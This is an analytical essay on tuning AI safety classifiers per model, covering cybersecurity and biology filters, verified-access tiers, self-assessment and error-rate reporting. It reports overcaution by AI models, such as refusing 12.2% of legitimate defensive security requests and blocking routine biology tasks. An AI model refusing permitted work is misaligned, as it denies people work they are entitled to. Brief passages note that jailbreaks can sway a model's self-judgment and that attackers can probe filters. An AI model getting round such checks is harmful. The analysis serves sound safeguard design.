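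The ratings assume that the model answers fully and correctly, so they exaggerate the danger of a hard request to a weak model, which may not be able to carry it out. A developer can avoid this by keeping one set of written rules and choosing a different cut-off for each model.

If the developer can use only one cut-off, a strict one may be the safer choice. In the example of 1,000 requests with a 2% chance of harm, blocking them on the weak model loses 800 units (980 − 180), while allowing them on the strong model loses 19,000 (19,980 − 980). The strict cut-off is therefore better unless the weak model handles more than about 24 times as many of these requests as the strong one. Cheap models often handle far more traffic, so either setting could turn out better. Separate cut-offs would avoid both losses.

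A trial on a weaker model, such as the one Anthropic ran on Opus 4.7, has a benefit that the rule leaves out, because the developer learns how its filter performs before using it on a more dangerous model. That information becomes less valuable as traffic accumulates, but each mistaken block does as much harm as before, so this benefit supports a trial with an end date. A developer can also measure many false positives in a shadow deployment, where the filter runs without blocking anyone. The best reason for a live trial is to learn how people appeal against blocks or try to get around them, which a shadow deployment wouldn't show.

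The filter was still imprecise after the Opus 4.7 trial and months of further work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the safeguards as "still stricter than would be ideal" and said it would reduce false positives after launch.

Governments can give developers another reason to be strict. In July 2026, Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that developers were under pressure to make the safeguards on every US model overly sensitive, so that the government wouldn't single their models out for export controls. A company that fears losing a product will block more than the rule recommends, because it weighs the penalty as well as the harm. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), "They've set a precedent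 that American models can't do defensive security research."

The pressure may have affected particular decisions, but it didn't make all of Anthropic's models equally strict. Opus 5, released less than a month after the controls ended, was allowed to search source code, and its classifiers intervened far less often than Fable 5's.

### The case for looser safeguards on weaker models

Strict safeguards can stop defensive work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 291 (12.2%). They refused some of the most important tasks most often, rejecting 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing weak points before an attack) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis.

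The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, but only 13.7% when the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks. The models may have learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, since attackers make such claims too.

These results illustrate the risk of badly targeted caution more than they measure current products. The models dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals. They also studied the models' own behavior, which a developer can't correct by changing a classifier's cut-off. Still, the results show that C can be high in security work, where defenders have to use the same vocabulary as attackers.

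Security researchers made similar complaints about Fable 5 in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that the model refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking the model to write secure code could trigger the safeguards. If a developer puts the same filter on a weaker model, such researchers lose their most obvious substitute.

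Developers answer that they can give defenders access without loosening the filters for everyone. In August 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter that called on AI companies to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers to help them prepare for attacks (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026).

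A week earlier, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had described one way to do this. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't prompt Mythos directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Limiting the output lowers H without weakening the model. Anthropic also promised fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet for verified defenders, and $35 million in credits for open-source security.

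This is a good answer for large organisations, but Claude Security was available only on Enterprise plans, and verification takes time and paperwork that a small team may not be able to manage. Moussouris expects that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to block defenders or greatly increase computing costs. This is close to what the rule implies for a weaker model.

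Biologists have similar problems. In the full results of the biology benchmark that LatchBio summarised (Wintermute, 2026), refusals ranged from 7% to 74% of routine tasks and from 1% to 62% of tasks with a hidden danger across 16 combinations of model and harness. Filters in the developers' APIs caused most of the refusals, before the agent had started to reason. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

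Some biosecurity groups share this concern. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that model safeguards often restrict beneficial work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that the vast majority of AI use in biology is legitimate and recommends protecting a "narrow slice" of hazardous information and abilities. These groups work to prevent biological disasters, so their support for narrower filters is stronger evidence than complaints from users who want fewer interruptions.

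Dangerous biology requests may be hard to tell from harmless ones, as the scientists who hid their purpose from Claude showed. A broad filter can be justified on a model that could help experts create new weapons, but it is harder to justify on one that can't. Anthropic's choice of the narrower biology filter for Sonnet 5.5 is therefore reasonable, even though Sonnet's general ability is close to that of Opus 5.5.

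Blocked users may also leave for models with fewer safeguards. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to verified access because he would have to wait several business days, show an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. On other occasions, the older model Claude sent him to had also resisted security work. He instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, to confirm the flaw, fix it and check the result.

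One blog post can't show how many people do this, but it does show that a developer can no longer monitor someone who has left. Counts of blocked requests don't measure that loss. If an attacker leaves, the developer also loses the chance to notice a pattern of misuse and warn others. Switching takes effort, though. The uplift method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* assumes that some people give up when causing harm takes longer, so a block can prevent harm even when a substitute exists. The extra effort helps most against casual misuse and least against the skilled groups that SANS describes.

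Finally, a block may only prevent things that other models can already do. This was a central argument of the open letter that Stamos organised against the June controls, and nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the letter said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 could do what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic got a similar result in its own tests on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

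Moussouris read that report and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She thought Fable 5 had helped with the ordinary cycle of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the patch, and that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. She expected many open and foreign models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

The argument is weaker when applied to building complete attacks. Stamos himself told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn the demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Someone can therefore agree with the letter about finding flaws and still support very strict limits on what the strongest models do with those flaws.

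Counting other companies' models as available tools also creates a problem when every developer does it. Suppose only three companies have models that can do a certain dangerous task. Each can say that its own block would achieve nothing because attackers could use the other two models. If all three drop their blocks for this reason, attackers get help that the companies could have prevented together. The argument also fails when a company applies it to its own older models, because it can restrict those too. The argument is much stronger once an open-weight model can do the task, because no group of companies can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

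## Fitting safeguards to each model on shared systems

A company can use most of the same filtering system across its models and still avoid spillover if it keeps each model's settings separate and checks them whenever a model or a filter changes.

### A setting for each model and each risk

The simplest method is a table of settings, with a row for each model and a column for each type of risk. Each cell contains a cut-off score and the action the system takes when a request scores above it. Suppose a shared text classifier gives the programmer's request for exploit code a score of 0.4. If the cut-off is 0.2 on Fable 5.2 and 0.6 on Sonnet 5.5, the system blocks the request on Fable and lets Sonnet answer it.

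How a developer handles a risky request can also vary by model. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into those it allows, monitors or blocks. A developer could monitor some requests on a weaker model that it would block on a stronger one. The user would get an answer, and the developer could still look for patterns of misuse later.

Separate settings prevent spillover through a shared component, because changing Fable's cut-off doesn't change Sonnet's. But developers may still copy settings between models. Five models and five categories require 25 settings, each backed by evidence from tests, and the quickest way to add a model is to copy the settings of the most similar one. A strict default can have the same effect, since a small model with a missing setting would get the strongest model's limits without anyone choosing them. A developer could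 make copied settings easy to find by recording the test result behind each setting and a date for reviewing it.

Records of earlier blocks need similar limits. If each flag records the model, the type of risk and an expiry time, the system can ignore a flag from Fable when the same person opens Haiku. The developer can still keep the flag for misuse reviews.

Anthropic already varies its settings in this way. For example, Opus 5.5 has a broader biology filter than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Test results give some support for that difference. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards on a test of designing new proteins, a task relevant to the filter. Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from a higher tier, scored 79.1%.

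### Narrowing Fable 5's biology filter

Separate cut-offs can't fix a classifier that confuses harmless requests with dangerous ones. The developer has to retrain such a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It considered this better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the filter. It then spent several weeks on the following changes:

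1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback.
3. It created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. The filter still blocked dual-use research, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

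The 85% applies only to biology, so the fall in total fallbacks depends on how many of a product's fallbacks were about biology to begin with. The following figures are invented and assume the same 85% improvement in both products:

| | Biology fallbacks, before → after | Other fallbacks | Total, before → after | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 900 → 135 | 100 | 1,000 → 235 | 76.5% |
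| Coding tool | 100 → 15 | 900 | 1,000 → 915 | 8.5% |

Programmers probably trigger the cybersecurity filter more often than the biology filter, so they would notice little change. The improvement in biology could also vary by product, because people who ask about symptoms benefit from the new rules while scientists who design molecules still get blocked.

A drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose 100 requests triggered the old classifier, and Anthropic wanted to block 10 of them. If the new one stops 15, including all 10, mistaken blocks fall from 90 to 5. If it stops 15 but catches only 8 of the 10, fallbacks still drop by 85%, but two requests that should have been blocked get through. Anthropic's announcement gives a general assurance on this point but no miss rate.

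Retraining a filter can help users of other models that share it. Opus 5.5 came out later with biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 users can still ask about subjects including lab results, symptoms and learning about biology, which the August update also opened up on Fable 5. They therefore probably benefited from work Anthropic did in response to complaints about Fable.

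### Three levels of access for security work

Even an accurate classifier can't determine from the text whether a penetration tester has permission. Verified access is meant to identify what Anthropic calls "known good actors" and change the settings only for them.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
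| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Plans | All paid plans and the API | Enterprise and the API | Enterprise and the API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
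| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Members may still encounter mistaken blocks and refusals by the model itself.

The programmer's request could fall under either of the first two tiers. Code that proves a crash is exploitable might count as confirming a flaw, which needs Defense Access, or as writing an exploit, which needs Red Team Access. If her firm uses a Team plan, it can get only Defense Access, which applies to everyone on the plan.

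Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, an organisation must also confirm that it replaces its API keys every seven days and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in. From 15 December 2026, it will need phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use long-lived keys.

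Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Testing firms need a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

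Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work on all the programme's models. The retention requirement excludes most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that doesn't yet support human review of safety flags. A security team on Bedrock needs the exemption even if it wants only Sonnet 5.5.

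Companies can't use the programme for products that let their own customers prompt the model. According to its October guidance, Anthropic may also turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence or whose governments could compel them to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

These decisions can affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A firm that Anthropic rejects can keep using the generally available models and reapply after seven days, but its competitors may already be working with fewer blocks.

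The newest version of Anthropic's programme page includes Opus 5.5 in every tier, and Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 confirms this. The help article that excludes Opus 5.5 is therefore out of date.

### Do users of weaker models face the strongest model's conditions?

Every tier covers the same models, from Sonnet 5.5 to Mythos 5.2. The conditions depend on the type of work, not the model, so a team that wants to analyse malware must meet the same requirements whether it uses Sonnet 5.5 or Mythos 5.2.

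This is reasonable for Opus 5.5. Without safeguards, it outscored Mythos 5.1 on both cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's comparison, scoring 67.6% to 61.7% on CyScenarioBench and 81.3% to 78.3% on CVE Rediscovery. The comparison doesn't include Sonnet 5.5, so it is harder to say whether that model needs the same conditions.

Anthropic already required data retention before Mythos, when the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet, though a company could limit retention to a separate workspace. The security requirements are more likely to have become stricter, since in October Anthropic let existing members keep their current access under their old security requirements.

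A company has practical reasons to use one set of conditions for several models. If a single key works for both Sonnet and Mythos, anyone who steals it can use Mythos, so the security has to suit the stronger model. Approving users once for several models also means they don't have to apply again when they move to a stronger model.

A separate grant for Sonnet alone would avoid the problem. It could require an identity check but allow ordinary API keys, since a stolen key wouldn't give access to Mythos. Anthropic would have to manage another tier, and the grant would make sense only if tests showed that Sonnet gives attackers much less help than Mythos does.

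For now, Sonnet users can get around the blocks through verification, but this can require them to meet conditions that may suit Mythos better. Those whose requests rarely trigger the filter may find the conditions more trouble than the blocks. Removing any block that Sonnet doesn't need would help everyone, including free users, without requiring verification.

### Verified access for biologists and OpenAI's customers

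Cyber approval doesn't change Anthropic's biology safeguards. A company that tests the security of DNA-synthesis machines might therefore need approval for both fields.

Anthropic opened its strongest models to biologists gradually. Its rare disease grants, which stopped taking applications on 2 August 2026, paid for research with Opus and other models approved for biology. Anthropic said projects likely to trigger its classifiers might qualify for exemptions. When it later expanded support for academic labs, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos.

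The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic says it is for organisations that do legitimate life sciences research, and limits its use to their internal research and development. Independent biologists may therefore have no equivalent of the individual Defense Access available to security researchers. But Sonnet 5.5 already has the narrower biology filter, so some biologists can avoid blocks by using it instead of applying to the program.

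OpenAI has used a similar division for cybersecurity. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels:

- The default version had standard safeguards for general work.
- Trusted Access for Cyber gave verified defenders "more precise safeguards" for tasks such as malware analysis and testing patches.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber was a preview for authorised red teaming and penetration testing. It was the most permissive level but required stronger verification and tighter account controls.

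The first two levels let people use the same model with different safeguards, so defenders didn't need access to a more permissive model. These levels applied to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI may have changed the conditions for its current models. But it has continued to make separate cyber models, including GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI describes a special access programme for biology, open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and planned work, and the programme allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Researchers at a small lab without a service agreement would still face that friction.

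### Asking the model to judge its own conversation

A developer can also prompt a model to judge whether its own conversation breaks the rules, which is called self-assessment. This can take little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only needs to write a short verdict. It also avoids running a separate large model alongside a small one.

In a test on Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed or conversations that the classifier flagged by mistake.

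A 1% false positive rate is too high for most automatic blocking. In a million harmless conversations, it would cause about 10,000 false alarms, twenty times as many as a filter with the 0.05% rate Anthropic measured in its 2026 shadow deployment. It would be more acceptable in a first check that passes suspicious conversations to a better classifier. The probe in Anthropic's system forwarded 5.5% of traffic, so a second classifier would have less to check after self-assessment. But a second classifier can't catch conversations that the first check misses, and self-assessment missed 22% of those the stronger classifier would have flagged.

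Fable 5's results can't be applied to Haiku, because the same model has to understand the conversation and judge it. A small model may not recognise that an ordinary-looking laboratory step is dangerous. This matters less if the model also lacks the knowledge to help, but a model can translate or reorganise dangerous text without understanding it. An overly cautious model might flag too many harmless conversations, even if it is good at spotting harmful ones.

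Jailbreaks are another weakness of having a model screen its own requests. An argument that gets the model to treat a harmful request as legitimate may also change its safety verdict, because the model processes the same text both to answer the request and to screen it. A separate classifier might not be misled by the same argument.

Self-assessment can reduce spillover because a developer doesn't have to put the strongest model's classifier on every tier. But it usually relies on a written instruction, and models can respond differently to the same wording. Unless the developer tests the instruction and chooses a cut-off for each model, self-assessment could become another shared component that restricts some models too much.

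### Testing a changed filter on every model

Before releasing a change to a shared filter, a developer can test it on harmless and harmful requests for every model that uses it. If a text classifier reads only the request, the developer can score each request once and apply each model's cut-off to that score. A classifier that also reads answers needs a separate run for each model, because a strong model may write working code where a weak one writes only an outline. Probes also need a separate run for each model.

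Small tests can miss a large change in the error rate. Suppose an update doubles the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake from 0.05% to 0.1%. In a test of 1,000 requests, the expected number of mistaken blocks rises from 0.5 to 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 requests, it rises from 50 to 100, and the change is clear. A shadow deployment on each model's real traffic can supply that many requests without interrupting users.

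The developer should also look separately at the fields most likely to be affected. If most users ask about recipes and spreadsheets, a rise in blocks on security questions could go unnoticed in the overall average. Checking a smaller set of security requests would show the rise sooner. In a trial on a weaker model, these results could also help the developer decide when to end it.

Anthropic has promised to test changes to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, after the length limit for Opus 4.7 affected other models. That promise doesn't cover Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic checked the retrained biology filter before releasing it on Fable 5, but no developer appears to have publicly committed to testing every filter change on every model that shares the filter.

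### Telling users what blocked them

Anthropic's API normally gives a category for each block, which helps users find the cause. In a WaveSpeed blog post, the author reports that Fable 5's cyber classifier had triggered twice, both times on harmless security-related requests, and that its biology classifier never had. Without the category, the author might have blamed the model for being too cautious.

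A category doesn't show whether the developer chose the filter's settings for the model in use. Adding a version number for the filter and its settings would help. If blocks on Sonnet and Fable had the same number, users would know that the two models shared a setting and could ask why. The number would also help the developer find every model affected by a mistake, and it wouldn't need to reveal the cut-off.

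The company could also tell users which passage triggered the block, so they could remove an old file or message instead of starting again. But this would make the filter easier to probe, since an attacker could keep rewriting the passage until it got through. The company might therefore offer this only to verified users, or only for less dangerous categories.

### Publishing error rates for each model

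Developers could publish false positive rates by model and type of risk. These would help customers choose a model and make it easier to spot a weak model with an unexpectedly strict filter. To be useful, each rate needs a date, because a developer can change a classifier without changing the model. It also needs a clear unit. On Frontier-Bench, for example, Fable 5's flag rate was much higher per call than per attempt.

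No developer seems to publish such rates regularly. Anthropic has released some one-off figures, including the flag rates for Fable 5 and Opus 5 on Frontier-Bench. It almost certainly has more, because it charges for some early blocks in the categories where it says false positive rates are lowest, and it must have compared the categories to know that. But it doesn't give the rates when it explains these charges, and customers can't check how often they are charged for a mistaken block.

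Developers could also publish test scores with and without safeguards. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The two are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards, so a scientist can see that the safeguards had little effect on this test. But the comparison lists Opus 5.5's cybersecurity scores only without safeguards, so a security team can't tell how much of that performance it would get without verified access.
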